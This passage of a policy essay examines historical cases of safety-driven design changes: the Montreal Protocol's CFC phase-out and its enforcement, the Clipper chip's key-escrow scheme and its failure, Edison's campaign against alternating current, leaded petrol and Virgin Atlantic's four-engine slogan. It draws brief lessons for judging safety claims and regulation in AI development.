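**Staged cuts.** Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Since nobody could count the gas leaking from every refrigerator, the treaty defined a country's consumption as

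$$\text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

Governments could get these figures from a few factories and from customs records. The treaty also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-113, a cleaning fluid, has a weight of 0.8 and CFC-12, a refrigerant, a weight of 1, so a country that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-113 could keep 80 tonnes of CFC-12. Each country could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

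From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. But governments decided against restricting products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, because customs officers could not distinguish them from products made without CFCs.

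Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person got ten more years to comply, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. China and India still stayed out of the treaty until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both the fund and the trade limits were in place by then, so their effects are hard to separate.

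Governments are still arguing about the fund's size. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat says $335 million of that was carried over. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). The large carryover suggests that countries have been slow to spend what they already had.

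Governments could apply to keep using CFCs where they had no adequate substitute, as with asthma inhalers. The treaty also exempts feedstock, meaning CFCs that factories turn into other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. That exemption now looks too generous. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) reports that a 2022 scientific assessment found larger emissions from feedstock than expected. Governments tried to agree on the problem in November 2025 but failed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

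Members of the Montreal Protocol must review its controls at least every four years in light of new scientific and technical evidence. They can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without national ratification, but adding a new chemical requires it. Because the controls could be revised, governments needed to agree only on a first step in 1987, which was a 50 percent cut in CFCs. In 1990 they replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

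### Did the substitutes come first?

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it also campaigned against regulation. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, but in early March 1988 it still refused to set a date for ending production. Later that month, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would phase out CFCs.

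DuPont may have supported a ban because it expected to gain from one. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them, while a substitute would cost more and DuPont could patent the process for making it. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made a similar argument in a 1997 paper on the company's strategy. During the negotiations, some European officials suspected that American firms already had substitutes ready. If they were right, the treaty mostly confirmed a change that the largest CFC producer wanted.

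Gans argues instead that regulation stimulated both the research on substitutes and their adoption. The dates mostly support this. Chemists had known about HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, for decades, but no company was selling it in quantity in 1987. Manufacturers had not finished testing its toxicity or found lubricants that worked with it. DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont and its British rival ICI both opened commercial plants around the end of 1990, so DuPont had little lead.

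Before the treaty, the knowledge needed to make a substitute existed, but a usable product did not. Without a legal limit on CFCs, few customers would have paid several times as much for one. The prospect of profit can still explain why DuPont stopped resisting. Switching also cost less than many companies had feared, because some did not need a new gas. Electronics manufacturers, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

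### Smuggling and the return of CFC-11

World consumption of CFCs, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. The treaty required developing countries to end their consumption by 2010. According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its CFC factories in 2000 with money from foreign donors. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990, at $1.37 a pound, and raised the tax to $5.35 by 1995. Like the match tax, it made the substitutes more competitive, but it also made smuggling profitable. Smugglers brought in CFCs from countries that could still make them, often labelled as recycled gas.

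The most serious known violation came to light in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012. Emissions rose even though countries were reporting almost no production.

The scientists worked out emissions from the concentration of the gas in the air. If $C$ is the concentration and $\tau$ is the average time the gas survives, then $C/\tau$ disappears each year, and emissions must equal that loss plus any change in the concentration:

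$$E = \frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{dC}{dt}$$

Suppose the air contains 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11 and the gas lasts 52 years on average. Then about 4.4 parts per trillion disappear each year. If the concentration falls by 2.0 a year, emissions must be adding 2.4. If the fall then slows to 1.4, emissions have risen to 3.0, an increase of 25 percent. One part per trillion is about 23,000 tonnes, so the extra 0.6 is about 14,000 tonnes a year.

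Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but those leaks should decline slowly, and changes in the wind could explain only part of the difference. The concentration of CFC-11 was also increasing in the Northern Hemisphere relative to the Southern. Samples from Hawaii with extra CFC-11 contained other industrial gases, which suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies confirmed that they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

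China inspected foam companies, shut down illegal production and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The treaty had no inspectors who could enter Chinese factories, but scientists discovered the violation without them. They took about five years to detect and report the increase, and could do so only because they had been measuring the gas for decades for scientific reasons.

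### Replacing the replacement

Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which destroy much less ozone, and with HFCs, which destroy essentially none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 global use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. That year, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

| Refrigerant | Main hazard | Limit in richer countries | Limit in most developing countries |
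|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, sulfur dioxide, methyl chloride | Toxic, and some can burn | None under the treaty | None under the treaty |
| CFCs | Destroy ozone and warm the climate | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| HCFCs | Destroy some ozone and warm the climate | Nearly complete phase-out by 2020 | Nearly complete phase-out by 2030 |
| HFCs | Warm the climate | 85 percent cut by 2036 | 80 percent cut by 2045 |
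| Propane, isobutane | Flammable | None under the treaty | None under the treaty |

According to the Ozone Secretariat, 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the Kigali Amendment, and production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Secretariat expects the HFC cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Many new household refrigerators use isobutane, so manufacturers have partly returned to the flammable gases that CFCs replaced. The safest choice of refrigerant depends on engineering as well as chemistry, and isobutane is safe to use now because modern refrigerators are better sealed than those of 1930 and hold only a small amount.

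The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

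The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the CFC phase-out is working. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026) attributes to unusual weather. The 2026 hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

### Why these phase-outs were possible

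A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to watch. The same companies expected to sell the substitutes. A treaty that destroyed their business would probably have met much stronger resistance.

Most customers paid only a little more. If a household refrigerator holds 200 grams of refrigerant and the substitute costs $10 more per kilogram, the gas adds $2 to the cost of the machine, although the manufacturer must also pay to redesign the compressor. Match companies also had a substitute that lit in the same way. Neither case shows that countries would cooperate to give up a design much more useful than its replacement.

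Scientists could also detect cheating on CFCs from outside the country responsible, whereas air samples cannot show which architecture an AI developer is using. But detection does not guarantee a response. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22, remain well above what countries report, and EIA International says this raises doubts about compliance with the Kigali Amendment. In November 2026 governments asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported a WMO warning that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

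## Government purchasing and export controls: the Clipper chip

Most countries that gave up white phosphorus matches and CFCs made them illegal to sell. In April 1993 the US government tried to change the design of encrypted telephones without banning other designs. It wanted manufacturers to use the Clipper chip, which scrambled calls with a secret cipher but let police with a court order unscramble them. The government planned to buy thousands of the phones itself, and export controls held back rival products. Few other customers bought the phones, and the project was over by 1996.

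### An encrypted phone for $1,000

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, almost no one outside governments and armies had the best methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to communicate securely, and companies began to build products on it in the 1980s.

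In 1992 AT&T finished testing the TSD-3600, a portable device that encrypted calls on an ordinary wired phone. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard cipher. Officials feared that cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. At the Justice Department's request, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, developed the Clipper chip as an alternative. In a February 1993 briefing for the White House, FBI director William Sessions (1993) described a plan to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $1,000 each, probably with money from forfeited criminal assets. AT&T recalled its DES devices when the government announced Clipper, according to Crypto Museum.

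Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million ($2^{24}$) times as many. Outside experts who examined the cipher estimated that 36 years would pass before the cost of trying every Skipjack key fell to the 1993 cost of trying every DES key. This corresponds to computing costs halving every 18 months.

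### How police could listen to a call

In key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key and releases it only under agreed conditions. Each Clipper chip had a serial number and a unique key, $K$. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held one component of that key and the Treasury held the other. Combining them bit by bit gave the full key:

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

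The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If $K_1$ is 1010 and $K_2$ is 0110, for example, $K$ is 1100. Someone who stole only $K_1$ would learn nothing about $K$, because $K_2$ could be anything. The real components were 80 bits long.

A call between two Clipper phones worked like this:

1. The two devices agreed on a new session key, which they used only for that call.
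2. Each chip used Skipjack and the session key to encrypt outgoing speech and decrypt incoming speech.
3. Each chip also encrypted the session key with its own unique key, added its serial number, and encrypted the result with a "family key" shared by many chips. It sent this package along with the call.

According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), police would then take these steps:

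1. Get a court order for the wiretap and record the encrypted call.
2. Use the family key to read the chip's serial number.
3. Take the serial number and the court order to the two agencies, which would release their components.
4. Combine the components into the chip's unique key, use that to recover the session key, and decrypt the conversation.

A chip's unique key never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt all of the device's past and future calls. When an industry group objected, NIST replied that procedures for handling the keys were outside the scope of its technical standard.

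The NSA also kept Skipjack secret. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), this ensured that nobody could build a phone that used the cipher without the escrow feature. Manufacturers had to put the cipher in a tamper-resistant chip for the same reason, because users could alter software. NIST cited estimates that one version of the chip would resist a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million over one to four years.

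### Orders, a standard and export licences

Using Clipper was voluntary. The president told the Attorney General to ask manufacturers to install it, and the government planned to create demand through its own purchases. A federal standard issued in February 1994 allowed but did not require agencies to specify escrowed encryption in their purchasing documents. Without it, they would have needed a formal waiver from the DES standard to do so.

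Officials hoped that federal purchases would make Clipper the usual choice across the market, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history published by a think tank that favours strong encryption. Arthur's model gives this plan some support. Encrypting phones have increasing returns, because each one is useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible phone, so a large early buyer might have tipped the market towards Clipper.

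The escrow system also needed many users to be worth its cost. NIST expected it to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If only the 9,000 phones in the FBI plan had used it, running it would have cost about $1,800 per phone each year, more than the phone itself. With a million phones, the annual cost would have fallen to $16 per phone.

Export controls gave Clipper an advantage over its rivals. American law treated encryption products as munitions, and the State Department usually refused to license software with keys longer than 40 bits. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in 13 days, but would need about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. In February 1994, the White House (1994) announced new procedures that would let companies export Clipper products to most countries.

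The export controls affected Americans too. Large software companies could make one version with strong encryption for home and another with weak encryption for abroad, but many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one everywhere.

### The case for escrow

The government said Clipper would protect the public as well as help the police. Buyers would get stronger encryption than most commercial products offered, and police would gain no new legal powers. American courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, 76 percent of them in drug investigations, and encryption without escrow could have made such orders useless. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, argued in Wired that unrestricted encryption harmed people, citing the case of a suspected child abuser in California whose encrypted files the police could not read.

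The government's motives included public safety and the concern, stated in the president's directive, that encryption exported from the United States could thwart American intelligence work abroad.

Critics asked why a criminal would choose the one phone whose keys the government held, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal or terrorist group would. NIST answered only that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable. A better answer is that many criminals use whatever is convenient, and would have used Clipper if it came in every phone. The benefit to police therefore depended on Clipper winning most of the market, and putting a few thousand phones in government offices would not have provided it.

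### Opposition and poor sales

NIST received 320 comments on its proposed standard, and Kehl and colleagues count only two in favour. The comments are weak evidence of public opinion, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed Clipper, collected and forwarded 225 of them. A CNN/Time poll from March 1994, which is better evidence, found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip.

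The computer industry also opposed it. Through their trade association, 26 large companies questioned whether the plan made economic sense, including Apple, IBM and even AT&T, which was building the phone. Companies disliked depending on a single supplier for the chip and feared that the voluntary standard would become compulsory. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the American government held.

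In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the Clipper chip's escrow feature and still make encrypted calls. AT&T's telephone security device, which used the chip, was already selling poorly. Blaze later wrote in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the device's only major customer, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

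### Free software and foreign rivals

Meanwhile, strong encryption was available for free. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files. His supporters posted it only on American sites, but it still reached users abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges.

The export rules also looked absurd when applied to software. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer named Phil Karn that a book containing encryption code could leave the country freely but a disk containing the same code could not, even though a foreign reader could type in the code from the book.

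The government dropped the secret cipher but kept promoting escrow. In 1995 and 1996 it offered to let companies export software with stronger encryption if approved private organisations held the keys. Most of the industry still objected, and in 1997 the European Commission rejected the American approach because it would threaten privacy and growth and would probably not work.

By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption too. In a 1998 study, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that export controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The estimate was rough, but it gave Congress and the White House a reason to listen to the companies. The administration had already moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all limits on exporting retail products, and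 new rules followed in January 2000.

### Which cause mattered most?

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the NSA but probably did not decide the outcome, although Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow". Most of the opposition came before it, and engineers could have corrected the flaw in a later chip. The escrow plans of 1995 and 1996 did not use Clipper's design, and they also failed.

Lack of demand explains more of the Clipper phone's failure. Blaze blames both the escrow feature and the high price. AT&T expected to charge the government about $1,000 whether the device used DES or Clipper, so escrow did not make it more expensive. AT&T also made versions with other ciphers, which did not sell widely either. Few people seem to have wanted a $1,000 encrypted phone of any kind, and escrow gave those who did a reason to choose another product.

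Foreign competition and free software explain the end of the export controls better than they explain the failure of the Clipper chip. PGP could not encrypt a phone call in 1993. But as more communication moved to computers, controlling the supply of one chip gave the government less and less influence over how people encrypted their messages.

The Navy's early orders gave light-water reactors a lead in a market where utilities wanted nuclear power. Federal orders for Clipper could lower its price, but they could not make customers want a phone whose calls the government could decrypt. Customers who refused it also had an alternative that anyone could copy at almost no cost.

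Clipper is therefore good evidence about designs that the government prefers but users dislike and can replace with free software. It is much weaker evidence about safer designs that users hardly notice, such as a new refrigerant, or ones whose rivals are expensive to build. AI methods can also spread by copying, but training a leading model still takes an enormous amount of computing power.

### Access to encrypted data since 2015

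The debate resumed after Apple and Google announced in 2014 that they would encrypt smartphones by default. In the 2015 paper *Keys Under Doormats*, 15 security experts, including Diffie and Blaze, argued that guaranteed police access would make systems more complex and create stores of keys for attackers to target. It would also conflict with the newer practice of deleting keys after use so that a thief who steals one can't read old messages, which Clipper's permanent chip keys would have allowed.

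Britain has since used a legal order instead of purchasing. It gave Apple a secret "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to a customer's online storage on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the contents. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Britain later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple challenged it again (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

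On November 19, 2026, a British tribunal confirmed that the government had served Apple with the encryption notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The argument for government access has changed little since 1993. A British government spokesperson said that judges can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different".

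Britain had more influence over Apple than the Clinton administration had over phone buyers, because one company could remove the encryption feature for a whole country. Even so, Apple kept offering it elsewhere, and British users can still encrypt files with other software before uploading them.

The European Union has moved away from requiring access to encrypted messages, at least in its proposed law on child sexual abuse. The European Commission's 2022 draft would have let authorities order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They were still arguing over what companies may search for in other messages and whether a judge must approve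 the searches, and were due to meet again on December 8. A temporary law lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until April 2028.

The EU's April 2025 security strategy, ProtectEU, still called for ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data, as PC Format's *Unia Europejska* (2025) reports.

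## Safety claims by competing firms

The US government promoted the Clipper chip through its own purchases and its power over exports. A company can also influence which design wins, by persuading customers and lawmakers that its rival's design is dangerous. Thomas Edison's company campaigned this way against alternating current in the 1880s and wanted it restricted. The company's central claim about the hazard was true, but alternating current still won, and most homes now use it.

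### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm can profit from a safety rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a rule adds £2 to the cost of making one firm's lamp and £10 to the cost of making a competitor's. If the competitor raises its price by £10, the first firm can raise its own by almost as much and earn nearly £8 more on each sale. A ban on the competing lamp would be worth even more to the first firm.

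The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of politics "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists disapprove of drinking, so they campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle says he got the idea while reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He had expected companies to oppose expensive rules, but found some worried that the rules might be dropped.

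The theory explains why a rule has support, but not whether it is a good rule. Drinking does the same harm whether or not bootleggers profit from Sunday closing. DuPont may have backed limits on CFCs partly because it hoped to sell the substitutes, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

### Two ways to light a city

In 1882, Edison opened a power station in New York that supplied direct current, which flows one way, at 110 volts. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, a 1992 history, he chose this voltage partly because higher voltages gave worse shocks. He also invented a fuse for the system and put its wires underground. But copper was expensive, and sending power more than about a mile at 110 volts required too much of it.

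In 1886, George Westinghouse began selling a rival system that used alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again at the house. Engineers had no practical way to do this with direct current.

The voltage matters because a wire wastes power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Delivering power $P$ at voltage $V$ takes a current of $P/V$, so a wire with resistance $R$ loses

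$$\left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

Raising the voltage from 110 to 1,000 volts cuts the loss by a factor of about 83. Alternatively, an engineer can keep the same loss and use one eighty-third of the copper.

| System | Voltage in the street | Voltage in the house | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's direct current | 110–220 | 110–220 | Fires and short circuits |
| Arc lamps, on either current | 2,000 or more | Rarely used in homes | Deadly overhead wires |
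| Westinghouse's alternating current | About 1,000 | About 50 | Deadly street wires, and transformer faults |

Edison was right that alternating current is more dangerous at the same voltage. By modern estimates, in a shock lasting longer than a heartbeat, fatally disrupting the heart takes nearly four times as much direct current as alternating current at mains frequency. But customers were choosing between systems that ran at different voltages. Westinghouse's street wires were much deadlier than Edison's, while its wires inside a house normally carried less than half the voltage of Edison's.

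A faulty transformer could let the street voltage into the house. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) reports that Elihu Thomson, chief engineer of a third company, Thomson-Houston, advised against alternating current because of this risk until he had found a protective device for the transformer. His company began selling alternating-current systems in 1887.

Direct current had its own dangers. Edison himself described a short circuit in New York, at only 110 volts, that melted the wires, several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above.

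### Harold Brown's experiments

In November 1886, Edison predicted in a private letter that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. The letter is good evidence that his fear was genuine, because he wrote it more than a year before his company began its public campaign. The campaign opened in February 1888 with a pamphlet accusing competitors of infringing Edison's patents and endangering the public.

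Overhead wires killed several people in New York that spring. In June an electrical engineer named Harold Brown wrote to the New York Post calling for restrictions on alternating current. Brown had no known connection with Edison at the time, but Edison soon lent him a laboratory and an assistant.

On July 30, before an audience at Columbia College, Brown gave a caged dog shocks of direct current at up to 1,000 volts. The dog survived, and Brown then killed it with alternating current at 330 volts. Critics said the first shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later Brown killed three more with alternating current alone. In December, at Edison's laboratory, he killed four calves and a horse with about 750 volts of alternating current. He did not try direct current on the larger animals, so those tests could not show which current was more dangerous.

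Westinghouse fairly objected that Brown had used large, wet contacts to send the current through the brain and spinal cord, whereas most accidental shocks enter through a hand. But in *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post*, Westinghouse also claimed that alternating current was the less dangerous kind and that street current could "never, by any possibility, enter the house". Thomson had held back a product because street current could enter the house.

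In August 1889 the New York Sun published 45 letters stolen from Brown's desk. In *Letter from Frank Seymour Hastings to Harold P Brown*, the Edison company's treasurer gave Brown a list of Missouri officials and asked him to send each a pamphlet. In another letter, Brown asked Edison for $5,000 to help buy Westinghouse generators and stage a public test of their efficiency. Brown promised that Thomson-Houston would appear to be behind the project and that it would "head off investors". Hughes thinks Brown's offer of a $500 reward for the thief's conviction supports the letters' authenticity.

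### The executioner's current

New York replaced hanging with electrocution in 1888. Edison opposed the death penalty, but in December 1887 he wrote to a member of the state's commission, arguing that states that kept the death penalty should use the most humane method (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Alfred Porter Southwick*). He suggested Westinghouse's alternating-current machines.

After Brown's December tests, a society of doctors and lawyers advised the state to use alternating current for executions. Brown won the contract to supply the generators and obtained Westinghouse ones with Thomson-Houston's help. He could then tell the public that Westinghouse was selling the "executioner's current". The state needed two attempts to execute William Kemmler in August 1890.

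The electric chair was poor evidence about the safety of a well-insulated street cable, because it proved only that alternating current could kill a person strapped to electrodes.

### Rules that each side could accept

Brown wanted New York to limit alternating current to 300 volts and urged Scranton, Pennsylvania, to do the same. A 300-volt line needs about 11 times as much copper as a 1,000-volt line, so the limit would have removed most of the reason for using alternating current.

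Edison went further after a lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd in October 1889. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published that November and reprinted by Tesla Universe, Edison said he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely and cap direct current at 600 or 700 volts. The cap would not have restricted his network, which never exceeded 220 volts.

Edison acknowledged in the article that lower voltages would cost other companies money. An arc-lighting company could split one 2,000-volt circuit of 40 lamps into four 500-volt circuits, but it would need two and a half times as much copper. He thought safety was worth the money, and pointed out that New York already limited and inspected the pressure in steam boilers.

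According to Hughes, Westinghouse proposed a different rule, under which houses would receive only current that a transformer had insulated from the street mains. Edison's direct current could not pass through a transformer, so the rule would have barred his system from houses. Each man had proposed a safety rule that his own system already met and his rival's could not.

Some public inspectors did support a voltage limit. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* reports that the city's Health Department tested nine alternating-current circuits in October 1889, after Brown complained. The department found between 150 and 600 volts between the wires and the earth, even on circuits whose insulation had passed earlier tests, and recommended a limit of 260 volts. These measurements were better evidence of danger in the street than the dead dogs, although a voltage reading alone doesn't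 show how much current would flow through a person.

Brown also publicised a list of deaths. By 1890 he blamed alternating current for 30, while Westinghouse's investigators, who were not neutral either, accepted that it might have caused one.

In 1890, Virginia nearly passed a bill to restrict alternating current, and Edison testified at the hearings. Opponents pointed out that only two of the state's 14 cities and towns with electricity used his system. By then, the restriction would have hurt customers as well as Westinghouse.

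### Why alternating current won

Alternating-current systems were cheaper to build and run, according to the Edison Papers, a research project at Rutgers University, and new power companies increasingly chose them in the 1890s. Westinghouse said his company took orders for 48,000 lamps in October 1888, compared with 44,000 that Edison's company had sold in a year. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current systems too. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair with alternating current in 1893. By 1917 it made up more than 95 percent of the electricity generated in the United States.

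Engineers and regulators reduced the danger without giving up high voltage. New York cut down many of its overhead wires in the winter of 1889–90 and moved lines underground, although Edison had warned that this would only move the deaths into manholes and houses. Manufacturers improved the insulation. Electricians also began connecting the low-voltage side of each transformer to the ground, so that if the street voltage broke through, the current would run into the ground and blow a fuse. The American electrical code, first issued in 1897, made this connection compulsory for most house circuits in 1913.

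Edison was right that alternating current was dangerous, but he chose the wrong remedy. Anyone who argues against a design because it is more dangerous must also show that nobody can make it safe enough at a reasonable cost.

### Leaded petrol

Companies also have a reason to call their own products safe. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who later developed CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Midgley knew that blending petrol with alcohol also worked, but alcohol had to make up a sizeable share of the fuel, and nobody could patent it. A few grams of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon, and General Motors could control its sale through patents.

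In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Thomas Midgley, who had already had lead poisoning, washed his hands in the compound for reporters and breathed its vapour. He later gave a similar demonstration with a CFC. Neither was good evidence about harm that takes years to appear.

The US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in 1925. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust would poison the public slowly. A government committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee had only a few months to look for slow poisoning, and asked for longer studies. For the next four decades, companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research.

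Their assurances were wrong. Lead damages children's brains even at low levels, and leaded petrol spread it through the air of every large city. American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, when new cars had catalytic converters that leaded petrol would ruin. Yandle notes that some drivers used leaded petrol in these cars anyway because it was cheaper. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

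### Four engines for long haul

Airlines rarely advertise safety, because making passengers worry about one aircraft may make them worry about all aircraft. *Virgin Breaks Taboo and Talks About Safety in Ads* describes an exception by Virgin Atlantic. It also reports that Airbus had briefly run advertisements suggesting that its four-engined airliners were safer than Boeing's twin-engined ones, particularly over water.

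After British Airways chose the twin-engined Boeing 777 in the 1990s, Virgin responded by painting "4 Engines 4 Long Haul" on its aircraft, according to London Air Travel's *30 Years of Virgin Atlantic In Pictures (Part 3)* (2014). In 2002, Airbus put the same slogan on a billboard beside the runway at the Farnborough air show. Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, told reporters there that surveys showed passengers preferred four engines for crossing the Atlantic, a columnist recalls in *Time to paint over a slogan, VS*. The surveys measured passengers' beliefs, which are weak evidence about the risk of a crash. By then, regulators had let twin-engined aircraft fly up to three hours from an airport, based on their engines' service record.

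Airbus was also selling a long-haul twin-engined aircraft, the A330, with almost the same wing as its four-engined A340. Rolls-Royce (2009) lists only four-engined aircraft in Virgin's fleet that year. But twins cost less to fuel, and Virgin switched to them. By 2024 Virgin had committed to 19 A330neos, a newer version of the A330, according to Airbus' *Virgin Atlantic orders seven additional A330neo aircraft* (2024), and its chief executive was praising their fuel efficiency.

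### How an outsider can judge a claim

A profitable safety claim may still be true, so the first thing to look for is a test that was run by someone with nothing to gain and could detect the harm in question. Brown's tests on his largest animals could not show which current was worse, and the 1926 committee was independent but had too little time.

Another way to judge a safety claim is to consider what the claimant would give up under the rule it proposes. Thomson's warning was believable because it kept his company out of a growing market. Edison gave up nothing by proposing a 700-volt cap. An AI developer whose products all reason in text would likewise give up nothing by calling for a ban on latent reasoning, at least until latent reasoning becomes the cheaper option.

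A firm does not prove its good faith by accepting the same rule as its competitors, because the rule may burden them more. If a rule costs every company $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that makes $5 billion, but half of revenue for a firm that makes $10 million, which may have to close.

A safety claim is more believable if the claimant keeps making it after it stops serving their interests. Edison does fairly well by this standard. His company had bought the patents for an alternating-current system, and Edison says he protested and kept it off the market. The company dropped the claim once it had alternating current to sell. But a change of mind can be honest when the facts have changed. Thomson had a new protective device, and twin-engine aircraft had a better safety record by the time Virgin bought them. Claimants are easier to trust if they say in advance what evidence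 would settle the matter than if they cite it only after they have placed an order.

### Accusations between AI companies

In June 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied saying so and called the claim "the most outrageous lie". Huang also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic's competitors and loses revenue when governments restrict chip sales.

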